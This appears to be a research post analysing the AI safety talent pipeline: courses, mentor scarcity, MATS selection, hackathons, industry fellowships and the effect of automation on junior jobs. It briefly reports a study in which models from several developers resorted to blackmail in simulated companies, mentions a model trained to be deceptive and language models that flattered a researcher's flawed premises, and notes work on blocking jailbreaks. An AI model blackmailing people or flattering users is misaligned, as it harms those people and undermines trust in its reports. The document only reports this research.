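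The study can't isolate the effect of courses, partly because of a mistake in the form. Applicants who ticked "research program" saw the questions about courses, and those who ticked "structured course" saw the questions about research programmes, so the names they entered are unreliable unless they ticked both. The mistake didn't affect the count or the length of involvement, but nobody can use these answers to tell whether BlueDot graduates did better than people who had taken no course.

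Courses could still help in ways the count doesn't measure. Someone who has spent six weeks discussing AI risks will probably do better on the risk question, either because they understand the risks or because they have learned which answer people in the field expect. The author thinks this question matters mostly before applications reach mentors. But its AUC was still 0.612 among the 791 empirical applicants who applied to streams, so it seems to predict mentors' choices too.

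Engineering practice helps more directly. If ARENA raised Marta's mark for machine learning engineering by two points, her central score at MATS would rise by 0.35, which could get her past the cut-off if she were close to it. A research project that raised her mark for directly relevant research by two points would add 1, nearly three times as much.

### BlueDot's 25% claim

BlueDot Impact makes a much larger claim about jobs, saying on its home page that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. It doesn't define an impactful role, so readers can't tell whether it counts a three-month fellowship or a new post at an organisation where the graduate already worked. It also doesn't say who is in the denominator. Suppose 1,000 people start a course, 700 finish, 280 answer a survey and 70 of those report a new role. Those 70 are 25% of the people who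 answered, 10% of those who finished and 7% of those who started.

BlueDot's other figures are hard to reconcile with this one. A quarter of 10,000 people would be 2,500, but the page for its technical course says only that "100s" of the people it has trained now work on making AI go well. A 2025 BlueDot job advertisement, *Senior AI Governance Specialist*, said that about 1,000 of more than 5,000 people were in "high-impact jobs", or just under 20%. Recent graduates haven't had six months yet, many people may have started a course without finishing, and some roles may be in biosecurity or other fields. The figures could all be true under different definitions, but BlueDot doesn't appear to have published a definition or method for the 25%.

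It has done better in the past. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* tracks all 342 people offered a place on that year's course, including those who dropped out. BlueDot judged from their applications that 18 already worked on AI safety. In early 2024, it sent the group a survey and searched for everyone online, and found that 123 (36%) were working on AI safety roughly full-time.

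Of the 105 new people, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot says the course helped them get there sooner and do better work, which is plausible but based on what they told it. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes most of them wouldn't have entered the field without the course. The whole course cost around £150,000, or about £440 a student. If 15 of the 20 entered because of it, it cost £10,000 for each of them, which is cheap for a new researcher. But those 15 are about 4% of the 342 students, far below 36%, and the 2022 graduates had much less competition for jobs than today's do.

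Six of ARENA's 26 participants had full-time safety jobs lined up when they finished, but all six had secured them before the programme began. Another six were in hiring processes, and two of those processes had started because of ARENA. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", although neither had yet led to a job.

### Whether courses lengthen the queue

Courses can make the chicken-and-egg problem worse for the people who take them. Suppose mentors have 100 places and 500 qualified applicants, so 20% get in. If courses raise the number of qualified applicants to 750, only about 13% get in. Mentors can be choosier and may get slightly better fellows, but the same number of people enter the field, and many of those rejected have spent months preparing.

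Courses could in principle reduce the number of applicants by persuading some people that the work doesn't suit them, but ARENA participants became more confident on average that AI safety was the right field for them. Their average confidence rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10, and at the end only one of them had no plans to look for a job in the field.

Defenders of courses reply that trained applicants take up less of a mentor's time. Someone who can already train a model doesn't spend the first three weeks of a 12-week fellowship learning how. If courses cut the mentor time each fellow needs by a fifth, the same mentors could supervise 125 people, and one in six of the 750 applicants would get in. To bring the acceptance rate back to one in five, courses would have to cut that time by a third, and mentors would have to spend all the time saved on extra fellows rather than their own research.

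A saving that large seems unlikely, because courses mainly replace help with code and basic concepts, which a research manager or a more experienced fellow can often provide. A mentor's scarcest contribution is judgement about which experiments are worth running, and five weeks of exercises with known answers do little to reduce the need for it. The reply is more convincing for engineering jobs, where a research lead has already chosen the question and needs someone to build the experiment.

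BlueDot's ambitions would make the imbalance far greater. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* estimates that about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety and argues that the field needs 100,000 by 2030, which means the field would have to more than double every year. Many of those people would work in policy, security or other jobs that don't need a research mentor, and BlueDot funds new projects and organisations that could employ some of them. But new research organisations need experienced leaders, and courses can't train them in a few weeks.

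## Small projects without a mentor

Most people who finish a course and apply to MATS won't get in, so it matters whether they can produce credible work on their own. The 15% yearly chance in the example of a hundred applicants was an assumption, and nobody knows the real figure. But individual cases show what takes up the time, and which parts of a mentor's job someone or something else can do.

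### One paper in eight months

In 2026, a workshop on machine learning security at ACNS, a conference on cryptography and network security, accepted a paper by an independent researcher and one collaborator. The researcher says the project took eight months. They spent two weeks convincing themselves that the idea could work and four months building it, evaluating it and collecting results. Writing the paper took about another four months, partly because they made strategic mistakes.

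A mentor would probably have saved the most time on the writing. Someone who has published ten papers knows which comparisons reviewers will ask for and which venue suits the result, and can say so before drafting begins. If that had halved the writing time, the project would have taken about six months. The researcher also regrets not emailing the people whose papers the project built on, who might have spotted problems early.

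The two of them did get strategic advice from people in other fields, and the researcher thinks anyone attempting this needs somebody knowledgeable to check their thinking. A workshop also has a lower bar than a main conference. But they had no mentor in AI safety, and a stranger can now look up the paper and see that it passed review, which is enough to refute the strictest version of the premise. An OpenAI employee with no degree has also described publishing machine learning papers without much mentorship before being hired, but warned that the case was unusual.

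It may be unusual, judging by the researcher's friends. About a dozen of them have taken BlueDot courses, and very few have published peer-reviewed technical safety work. Many applied to competitive fellowships such as MATS, and none got in. They said they gave up on research because they lacked mentorship and guidance. One person's friends aren't a representative sample, and counting only peer-reviewed work leaves out good blog posts. Still, these friends were keen enough to spend their evenings on a course.

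The researcher also found it hard to judge their own work. They gave the security paper a 70% chance of rejection, but it was accepted. They had given an earlier economics paper a 65% chance of acceptance, but it was rejected. If both forecasts had been sound, the chance of both papers going against them would have been about 10% (0.30 × 0.35). Two papers are weak evidence, but a mentor who has seen many submissions should predict outcomes better.

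### Nanda's guide

In his guide to learning mechanistic interpretability, last updated in September 2025, Neel Nanda advises newcomers to learn the bare minimum and pick up the rest by doing research. He says the basics should take at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours. They include building a small language model and learning the standard techniques for examining what happens inside one. He thinks people from academic backgrounds often waste months reading papers before they write any code. Marta already knows some of this material, but someone starting from nothing with 10 hours a week would need about 20 weeks.

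Nanda next recommends two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. One of his suggestions starts from a paper showing that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a request. A newcomer can reproduce the result and then test it on a newer model, a fairly easy step because the same data can be used. Looking for a similar direction for another behaviour is harder. Nanda tells people to change their approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, and to spend at least an hour after each project working out what went wrong.

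He chose this order because some skills give much faster feedback than others. A researcher usually learns within minutes whether code runs, but may need months to learn whether an idea was any good. He advises newcomers to practise the fast skills first and avoid relying on the slow ones, for example by taking their question from an existing paper. He tells them not to worry about research taste at the start. Later they can practise it with little effort by reading a paper's introduction, predicting the methods and results, and then checking.

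After that, newcomers work in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint they decide whether to continue, and Nanda's default is to drop the project unless it looks truly promising. He also advises them to start publishing at this stage. He considers public research, including blog posts and preprints, the best credential for a job, a PhD or informal mentoring, and he thinks people overestimate how good a result must be for a preprint or a workshop. But the chicken-and-egg problem arises here too, because a first-time author on the main preprint server needs an endorsement from someone who has already posted several papers.

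Nanda still tells readers to make finding a mentor a major priority, and says he was very surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made when he began supervising. He also thinks interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone, because there is plenty of teaching material and most experiments are quick and cheap. His schedule may not suit a subfield where one experiment takes a week and costs thousands of dollars.

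### Where the two sets of advice differ

The independent researcher offers an alternative to Nanda's guide, advising newcomers to stay with one problem, write to less famous academics, submit their work for peer review even if they expect a rejection, and never work alone.

Nanda and the independent researcher mostly agree about emails. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people should write to a paper's first author instead of the famous academic listed last, or to someone who joined his team in the last six months. He answers requests for mentorship by pointing people to MATS. His guide suggests opening with a small request, such as a chat about the paper. The independent researcher would propose a simple extension of the paper or a comparison study, which is a bigger request but gives the author a reason to reply.

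Nanda and the researcher differ less on working alone than the researcher suggests. A friend told the researcher that Nanda's approach was to "do short sprint projects alone", but Nanda recommends finding collaborators and lists places to meet them, and his own fellows work in pairs. The researcher does go much further, estimating that explaining your thinking to a committed collaborator provides about 80% of the calibration you would get from a mentor. This guess from one person's experience seems plausible for catching muddled reasoning, but much less so for knowing whether somebody has already tried an idea, since two newcomers have usually read the same few papers.

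The researcher and Nanda mainly disagree about when to give up on a project. The researcher used to drop projects whenever they got difficult, and believes this kept them from contributing anything substantial. Nanda worries more about people who get stuck on a badly chosen first idea, although he too warns against switching so often that you never learn how to get unstuck. The successful security paper fits his rule quite well, because it began with two weeks of checking whether the idea could work, followed by a decision to carry on.

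The better default depends on how well a newcomer can judge a project after two weeks. Suppose one idea in five is promising. Someone with decent judgement keeps 80% of the promising ideas and 20% of the others, so half of the projects they keep are promising, and they find one to keep after about three sprints on average. Someone with poor judgement keeps 50% of the promising ideas and 40% of the others, so only 24% of the projects they keep are promising, barely more than the 20% they could expect by committing to their first idea. Switching often therefore helps most if a newcomer already has some research judgement or can consult someone who does. Half an hour with an experienced researcher might be most useful at the end of a sprint.

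They also disagree about where to publish. The researcher calls peer review "basically free mentorship" and strongly prefers it to blog posts and preprints, because anybody can say that a post is cool. Nanda thinks interpretability cares less about peer review than most academic subjects do. Reviewers give newcomers working alone a technical reading from someone with no reason to be kind, which is rare. But this feedback comes after the experiments are finished, when it's too late to choose a better question. Reviewers are also inconsistent, and Nanda cites an experiment at NeurIPS which found that a second committee would have rejected half of the papers chosen as spotlights. For most newcomers it makes sense to post a careful write-up first and then send a version to a workshop, especially one that doesn't count as formal publication, so that the paper can still go to a conference later.

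Neither Nanda nor the researcher has strong evidence for their advice. Nanda has supervised dozens of people, and many published quickly, but they had him as a mentor, so he can't infer much from them about someone following the guide alone. The researcher did manage without a mentor in the field, but only once, and changed several habits at the same time. Nobody has followed up the people who took either kind of advice.

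The researcher now wants to build an online course that collects the methods of several people who entered the field independently and matches newcomers with collaborators. They are looking for three to five people to help. Matching takes little mentor time, so it could grow quickly, but many pairs would probably stop working together after a few weeks. A hackathon requires a much smaller commitment, because strangers work together for only one weekend.

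### From a hackathon weekend to a paper

Apart Research runs AI safety hackathons, online and at local sites around the world. According to its *Fellowships* page, a team's hackathon project is also its application for the fellowship. Judges at a 2026 event on AI and biosecurity were to score each short write-up, plus any code and data, on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026, *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*). The best teams go on to a programme called Studio, where they polish the write-up and develop a proposal for further research. Some then join the fellowship and try to turn the proposal into a published paper.

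Apart's average costs come from a fundraising appeal, JaimeRV (2025), in *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent*:

| Stage | Length | Who gets in | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathon | A weekend | Open entry | $12,500 for an event of 300 or more people |
| Studio | 7–8 weeks | Usually the top 5–20% of projects | $1,000 per participant |
| Fellowship | 12–24 weeks | About 40% of Studio participants | $5,000 per participant |

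So roughly 2–8% of projects lead to the fellowship. Participants work at least 10 hours a week, remotely and normally without a stipend. They have a median of 4.3 years of professional experience, and about three-quarters have jobs. Marta would fit in well, and she could try the first stage without asking her employer for anything.

Fellows get some mentoring, with most of their support coming from research project managers and only light involvement from experts. In Apart's own fellowship, experts give a team their attention only after it has produced something they can look at, whereas most mentors have to decide whom to take on before seeing such work. Apart also runs partnered fellowships, in which experts set the projects and mentor the teams directly.

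By November 2025, more than 5,000 people had taken part in Apart Research's 45 hackathons and submitted 485 reports. Apart had supported 105 fellows, who had 22 peer-reviewed papers between them, or about one for every 22 reports and one for every five fellows. In early 2026 Apart reported 55 events and more than 6,000 participants but still 22 papers, though the newest projects had hardly had time to get through review. Apart deliberately drops many teams to concentrate on the best ones, and says it is working at capacity and can't support everyone who qualifies.

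Many hackathon entrants never submit a project. A hackathon on AI manipulation in January 2026 drew more than 500 participants but only 70 projects, so teams must have averaged about seven people if everyone took part in a submission. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report that Apart and the organisers of a workshop in Paris invited the best teams to present posters there, less than seven weeks after the hackathon. A poster is a weaker credential than a paper, but presenting one lets a newcomer take researchers' questions in person.

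*Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* (2026) describes one such weekend from an organiser's perspective. Thirty-three people came to a rented house, and reports were submitted by 25 of them, most of whom had never done AI safety research. Three of their 11 projects ranked in the top 5% of the 216 submitted worldwide, compared with about half a project expected by chance. The organisers reserved the winners' places for particular regions, so the percentile is a better guide than the prizes.

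These newcomers did have expert mentors available all weekend. The organiser believes no other hub did, which may partly explain why theirs did so well. The participants may also have been unusually able or determined, since 179 people had applied and 12 of those who came stayed until five in the morning to finish. The hub cost about $310 per report, not counting the organiser's unpaid time. Money and talent were easier to find than someone to look after the projects once the weekend was over. People wanted to keep working, but the organiser had a full-time job and couldn't give them enough support.

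Apart also reports 30 placements at more than 20 organisations. One participant, Sami Jawhar, joined METR largely because of a hackathon project. Another, Luke Marks, thinks the fellowship saved him one and a half to two years. JaimeRV picked these cases for an appeal to donors, and 30 placements among 5,000 participants is about 0.6%. Most people can use a hackathon to find out quickly whether they like the work, but it only occasionally leads to a job.

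### Grants and university supervisors

A grant can replace a fellowship stipend. Nanda recommends Open Philanthropy's early-career funding for people moving into the field, and BlueDot's larger grants serve a similar purpose. Apart's staff help participants apply for outside money, and one team won £60,000 from the UK AI Security Institute. With a grant, Marta could work 40 hours a week instead of 10. She would still have eleven ideas and no good way to choose between them, and the funder would have to judge a stranger from a form, much as a mentor does. Grants therefore work best for people who already have a first result and know what they would do next.

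Funders could instead pay for results. In one online discussion, an advocate of bounties suggested paying anyone who solves a stated problem, whatever their background. A student who works in mental health and runs experiments on their own hardware liked the idea, but objected to judging solutions by later citations. Citations favour people already in academic networks, and a newcomer who needs momentum can't wait a year to hear whether the work was good. Someone competent would still have to read the submissions.

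University supervisors are the largest source of research training outside the AI safety network. A machine learning professor who has never thought about misalignment can still teach a student how to design an experiment, choose a fair comparison and write a paper. The independent researcher considers a little-known academic in roughly the right area more than enough, and would settle for strategic advice from someone in another field. A supervisor outside the network is less able to judge whether a project matters for safety, or to write a reference that safety mentors know how to interpret. Such a reference may still help, since MATS streams ranked applicants with a referee in academic AI more than twice as often as applicants whose referees came from industry outside AI, as Marta's did.

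A full PhD is a much bigger step. Nanda, who doesn't have one, points to the four to six years it takes, the low pay and the wide variation in supervisors, though he grants that it offers unusual freedom to pursue a niche question. Defenders of PhDs reply that universities can train more researchers than MATS can. They also worry that academics willing to supervise AI safety keep leaving for industry. Some newcomers don't need to enrol. A student may find a PhD candidate at their own university who works on interpretability, even if no professor does.

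### Language models in place of a mentor

Language models can now do part of what mentors do. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the models are bad at expert-level work but good at lowering the barriers to entry in a field, and that newcomers who don't use them are making a mistake. A model can explain a paper, find earlier work on the same question and fix code at any hour. The student with the home hardware published a first paper on a model that Anthropic had trained to be deceptive, and says AI systems provided some of what a mentor normally would, especially quick feedback.

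The independent researcher had a worse experience, because language models reinforced their flawed premises and wasted a significant amount of their time. Both accounts are believable, because models are most useful where a newcomer can check the answer. If a model suggests a fix for a bug, the newcomer can run the code to test it. If the newcomer asks how to improve an experiment that can't answer their question, the model may simply suggest improvements, whereas a good mentor would ask why they were running it.

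Nanda's remedy is to write prompts in which agreeing with the user means criticising the draft. He pretends that a friend wrote it and wants brutal honesty, then asks the model for its harshest criticism. He also gives one model's answer to a model from another company and asks for the flaws. He admits that the second model may find too many, but he prefers that to finding too few. An experienced researcher can quickly dismiss the silly objections, but a newcomer may not recognise them and could abandon a sound project because of criticism the model was told to produce.

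Having a model write all the code also has a drawback. Nanda tells people doing programming exercises to use a model only as a tutor, because otherwise they won't understand what they've built. For research he encourages heavy use, but if a model wrote most of the original code, he recommends rewriting the most important experiments by hand before publishing. This takes time, and hurried newcomers are more likely to skip it than any other step.

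### When polished write-ups become cheap

The same tools make a newcomer's write-up less convincing. In the example of a hundred applicants, about half of the unmentored people with papers were strong. Suppose language models raise the share with a paper from 15% to 30% among strong unmentored applicants, and from 2% to 10% among weak ones. The number of strong applicants with papers then rises from 1.5 to 3, but the number of weak ones rises from 1.4 to 7, so only 30% of the unmentored applicants with papers are strong. A mentor who reads their papers therefore has a harder job than before.

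Mentors are already adjusting. Nanda thinks an email that discusses the recipient's paper intelligently is weaker evidence of interest than it used to be, because a model can write one. In September 2025 he still thought a link to research building on the paper took a fair amount of effort to produce, but that has probably become less true as models have got better at running experiments. Nanda and MATS have opposite rules on AI tools in applications, but under both, good prose alone helps an applicant less than it once did.

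Hackathon judges face the same difficulty and have less time. Clarity is one of the four things they score, and the easiest for a model to produce. The advocate of bounties suggested using models to screen out low-effort papers by checking their typos, style and treatment of earlier work. That would leave fewer papers to read, but a bad paper written with a model's help would pass at least the checks for typos and style.

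Newcomers can still offer evidence that is harder to fake. Marta could publish her code with the failed runs included, along with a dated log of what she tried and why she dropped it. A determined cheat could fake the log but would struggle to defend it in conversation. A mentor would probably learn more from fifteen minutes of questions about one abandoned experiment than from the finished write-up, but may not have the time.

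## From fellow to employee, and from employee to mentor

An employer has a better reason than most mentors to find that time, because it may later hire the person it supervises. Some employers now run their own fellowships, and others lend staff to one. These programmes should be the most likely to take a stranger to a permanent job, so they are a good test of whether a fellowship solves the chicken-and-egg problem or whether fellows just face it again when they next apply.

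### Anthropic, OpenAI and Astra

Anthropic's fellowship programme began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows. It now lasts four months, and more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic says that its researchers pitch projects and that fellows choose one and shape it with their mentors.

The first round of OpenAI's fellowship started on 14 September 2026. Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses several safety organisations (OpenAI, 2026). Constellation runs its own fellowship, Astra, with mentors from groups such as Redwood Research. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page gives its terms, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives the stipend for Anthropic's fellows.

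| | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months | Nearly 5 months | 5 months |
| Stipend | $3,850 a week | Monthly, amount not in the announcement | $8,400 a month |
| Computing | About $15,000 a month | Computing support and API credits | About $15,000 a month for experimental work |
| Entry | Good Python; no PhD, papers or machine learning experience needed | Research ability ahead of credentials | No AI safety experience needed |
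| References | Professional references | Reference contacts | At least two |
| Expected output | Public work, such as a paper | A paper, benchmark or dataset | A research project agreed with the mentor |
| Results | Over 65% published; over 35% joined Anthropic | None yet | Over 80% of the first cohort in full-time AI safety jobs |

Anthropic's 35% covers past cohorts. That means roughly 50 to 70 new employees, depending on how many of the 200 had finished, which is a lot for such a small field. Astra's 80% is harder to interpret because the page doesn't give the cohort's size. Its fellows have also had more than two years to find a job, since Constellation scheduled that round for January to April 2024.

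All three programmes play down credentials but want references. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI required letters, whereas OpenAI's own announcement asks only for contacts. Marta could easily name her two managers, but they have never seen her do research. Astra is more open about which referees it prefers, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* encourages applicants to include someone from the Constellation network when possible. Applicants for experimental research then take a coding test, work tests and an interview, which give those without such a referee a chance to make up some of the difference.

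The three programmes also overlap. Astra's page lists two mentors from OpenAI and one from Anthropic as taking part through their own companies' fellowships, which those companies run with Constellation. More than 300 people visit the Berkeley centre each week. A fellow there can become known to several employers at once, which is harder for someone working from home.

### What an employer gains

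A company that hires its own fellows keeps much of the benefit of what it learns about them, unlike the first employer in Pallais's experiment. It can also correct a mistake sooner. Suppose half the people who pass its interviews turn out well, and it takes a year to be sure about the rest. For every good hire, the company supervises on average one unsuitable person for a year. If a four-month fellowship revealed the same thing, it would supervise that person for only four months.

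Fellowships produce research as well as recruits. For recruitment alone, they would be expensive. Anthropic's stipend and computing budget come to about $125,000 per fellow, or around $360,000 for each one it hires, before counting mentors' time. One fellow's research produced a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, from only a handful of observed attacks. Anthropic says this became a key part of the safeguards on its deployed models.

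Because mentors pitch the projects, the employer strongly influences what fellows study. Anthropic wants work that fits its research priorities, though these range from computer security to the welfare of AI models. It has let fellows publish unflattering results, including a study of 16 models in simulated companies, where models from several developers resorted to blackmail. But outsiders can't see which questions mentors chose not to pitch. A fellow who hopes for a job also has a reason to prefer a project useful to the mentor's team to, say, a study of whether the company keeps its safety promises. Nobody seems to have measured how often fellows choose projects for this reason.

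OpenAI's fellows will have no access to its internal systems, so they can mostly study only what any outsider with API credits could. Others can check their results more easily as a result, but the fellows will learn less about the company's own safety work. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) points out that the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. If that report is right, fellows may find fewer safety teams to join.

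Some safety jobs at AI companies are hard to reach through any fellowship. The hiring managers MATS interviewed distinguished research from implementation, which means building a safety method into a product without making the product worse at other things. People can't learn this work outside the companies, and the companies mostly fill implementation jobs with engineers they already employ. One proposal was to let fellows practise on a large shared codebase.

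Fellows whom an employer doesn't hire may find it harder to get a job elsewhere. Suppose half of a company's fellows are strong, and it hires 60% of those and 10% of the others. It then hires 35% overall, and only 31% of the fellows it doesn't hire are strong. Another employer who knew only that they weren't hired would be right to think less of them. In practice, many fellows leave by choice or because the company has no opening, so the true effect is probably smaller. A frank reference from the mentor would help, especially if it explained why there was no offer.

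### The second queue

By the end of a fellowship, Marta would have a finished project and a calibrated reference, the two things she lacked at the start. But organisations short of supervisors mostly want people who need very little supervision, and a supervised project is poor evidence of that. If her mentor chose the question and caught the mistakes, an employer can't tell what she would have done alone, and a better mentor makes this harder to judge.

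Some fellowships now recruit people at this stage. Constellation says the organisations it hosts often find that candidates from established programmes lack the strategic thinking and initiative that full-time jobs require. Its *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* seeks junior people, such as MATS alumni, whose strategic thinking is "attested by previous mentors" or evident from their research, and highly recommends writing samples. A newcomer may therefore need a recommendation from one mentor to get another.

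The best-known estimate of how many people might join this queue is the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows projected to go through research programmes in 2026. It comes from *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, an April 2026 post announcing a residency run by Kairos and Constellation. According to a footnote, the projection is based on public and private information and on actual data up to late 2024. Readers can't reproduce it because the post gives no numbers for individual programmes.

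The 20 programmes behind the estimate range from MATS and the Anthropic fellowship to part-time ones such as AI Safety Camp and SPAR, whose mentees alone would make up about a third of the total. The estimate may count someone twice if they do two programmes in a year. It also leaves out OpenAI's fellowship.

Even so, there are probably many more fellows than openings. Suppose the roughly 1,100 technical and non-technical posts in 2025 grow by 30% in a year, and a tenth of the people in them leave. That makes 440 openings, about one for every five fellows. With BlueDot's higher estimate of 2,000 people in the field, the same assumptions give 800 openings, about one for every three fellows. Experienced outsiders will take some of these, but many fellows are students who don't want a job yet.

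Data on what fellows do next come from Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships. Clay went through their profiles by hand and found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. The results for the five largest programmes show that people use them at different stages:

| Fellowship | People | Did another before | Did another after |
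|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI (AI governance) | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos (European AI policy) | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA seems to be a step towards other programmes, while people more often join MATS after another programme. Clay found 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. Marta's plan of using SPAR to get into MATS therefore has precedents, though not many among 218 people.

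Clay could count only what people listed on LinkedIn. He thinks fellows are less likely to list the easier programmes, so he probably missed many who started at SPAR or the camp. Current participants also haven't had time to move on to anything else, which lowers the figures in the last column. He calls his choice of nine programmes somewhat arbitrary.

A second fellowship isn't necessarily a failure. Clay thinks it inefficient that over 10% of fellows do another one afterwards, but a commenter replied that some people need six months of funding and mentoring to change careers, while others need three. We can't settle this from the data, because profiles don't show whether someone turned down a job to do a second fellowship or had no offer.

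Clay also reports that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, but he judged this quickly and without a formal definition. If that figure includes people on fellowships and short grants, someone could stay in the field for two years without ever having a permanent job. In reply to a question, he estimated that about 4.5% of the people in his data worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Anthropic's fellowship could add to that group, since USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems.

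Fellowships seem to ease the chicken-and-egg problem for many people and postpone it for others until they look for a job. About 88% of the people in Clay's data listed no earlier fellowship, so these programmes are mostly open to people who haven't done one before. In an older MATS alumni survey, 39% of respondents said they would benefit from job recommendations.

The April 2026 post suggests that some fellows are applying for the wrong kind of job. It says research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while jobs such as running programmes or managing operations often attract five or fewer. The evidence is anecdotal and comes from organisations the writers know, and the post also announces a residency for such staff. The residency, planned for 15 to 30 people, aims to place most of those who want a job within a year. MATS has added a track for people who want to found organisations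 or help the field grow. More founders and managers could eventually create research jobs, but each new research team will need someone senior to lead it.

### What employers would change

The employers interviewed by MATS made three proposals that are directly relevant to the second queue. One was that every mentor should fill in the same evaluation of a departing fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would be easy, but the ratings MATS already collects may reflect little more than a general impression, and mentors might become more generous if they knew employers would read the scores. Asking mentors to compare each fellow with others they have supervised would be more useful, because "second best of twelve" is harder to inflate than "8 out of 10".

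Some organisations wanted four-week trials, purely to decide whom to hire, and thought they could assess four or five times as many people this way. In the 12 weeks of a typical fellowship, a supervisor can fit only three such trials, so the larger number must assume a longer fellowship or less supervision per person. Trials would also be less accurate. Suppose one candidate in five can work independently, and an employer judges 85% of people correctly after 12 weeks but only 70% after four. A supervisor who takes five people at a time could assess five in a fellowship or 15 in trials:

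| | One 12-week fellowship | Three 4-week trials |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 5 | 15 |
| Independent researchers found | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| Others passed by mistake | 0.6 | 3.6 |

The trials find more than twice as many good candidates, but most of the people who pass are not good enough. The trials would therefore work better as a first screen than as the sole basis for a decision. They are also a greater burden on candidates. Marta might get four weeks off work more easily than three months, but she would probably have no paper at the end if the employer turned her down.

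Other employers wanted to watch candidates for longer than three months, which extensions already allow. Pivotal offers up to six more months for strong projects. For its spring 2024 extension, MATS also expected fellows to find outside funding, and 36 of the 50 who applied got in. An extension tests independence better if the mentor gradually steps back, since six more months of close supervision would leave the employer still unsure whether the fellow can work independently.

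The programmes haven't settled on a length. Astra has grown from 12 weeks to five months since its first round, while Anthropic has cut its fellowship from six months to four. A longer programme gives employers more evidence about each fellow, but the same mentors can take fewer fellows over time.

### How fellows become mentors

A fellowship does most to relieve the shortage if its fellows later supervise others. Aryan Bhatt worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research during Astra, then joined Redwood, where he now runs a team. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean started work during Astra on a scenario that became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, and later co-founded the AI Futures Project. All three are now among the 45 mentors on Astra's page. Lifland and Dean were in the 2024 cohort, so they went from fellow to mentor in at most about two and a half years.

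These are Constellation's best-known alumni, and most people presumably take longer or never mentor at all. None of the programmes seems to publish how many of its fellows have become mentors. MATS has similar examples besides Arthur Conmy. It says Jesse Hoogland, once a fellow under Evan Hubinger, went on to lead Timaeus, an organisation that studies how models develop during training. MATS fellows can start supervising much sooner on a smaller scale, because SPAR accepts them as mentors.

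A rough calculation shows why this can't solve the shortage quickly. Suppose 100 mentors each take two fellows a year, and one fellow in ten becomes a mentor three years later. From the fourth year, the pool gains 20 mentors a year, minus any who stop mentoring. That is healthy growth, but far slower than the recent growth in applications to MATS. The pool would grow faster if more fellows became mentors, which depends partly on whether they find jobs where they can keep learning.

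Employers also decide whether their staff have time to mentor. A company that may hire the fellows has a reason to give staff that time, so its fellowship may create mentoring time that wouldn't otherwise exist. The fellowship may also draw staff away from mentoring in programmes such as MATS, whose fellows can go on to work for any employer. The announcements don't show which effect is larger.

Some funders' staff have also become mentors. Of the 34 strategy mentors on Astra's page, 13 work for Coefficient Giving, which also funds MATS. A fellow who impresses one of them gets a reference from someone who understands how grants work and may know the people who award them. But if the same organisation supervises newcomers and funds their next step, people whose ideas it dislikes may find it harder to get supervision or funding.

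### Automation and the junior job

The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, as AI systems took over more of the coding and routine experiments. At the time, most technical organisations still wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. A majority thought people who could open up new lines of research would become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had held up, John Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally checked.

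Since then, AI systems have become able to do more of a junior researcher's work. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Many fellows do similar work in their first weeks, when the mentor has chosen the question and the fellow has to get the experiment working.

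The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two case studies can't show how often agents fail, but they suggest that research judgement is harder to automate than coding.

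If agents mainly lack judgement, they will compete with fellows for the same scarce supervisors. A senior researcher with a free hour could check an agent's experiment instead of meeting a newcomer, and the agent may have the next result ready that afternoon. The newcomer's advantage is that she might be able to run a team in three years. Employers have less reason to wait for her if they need results this year or expect agents to have good judgement by the time she is ready. Junior jobs could therefore disappear before the field has trained enough senior people, which would worsen the chicken-and-egg problem.

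Agents could also help newcomers learn faster. Someone who can run five experiments in the time it used to take to debug one will see more ideas fail, and so may develop research taste sooner. They could also check the agents' routine work and bring only the difficult decisions to the mentor. But the interviewees said junior engineers often accept poor AI-written code, which somebody later has to rewrite, while senior engineers notice the problems and tell the system how to fix them.

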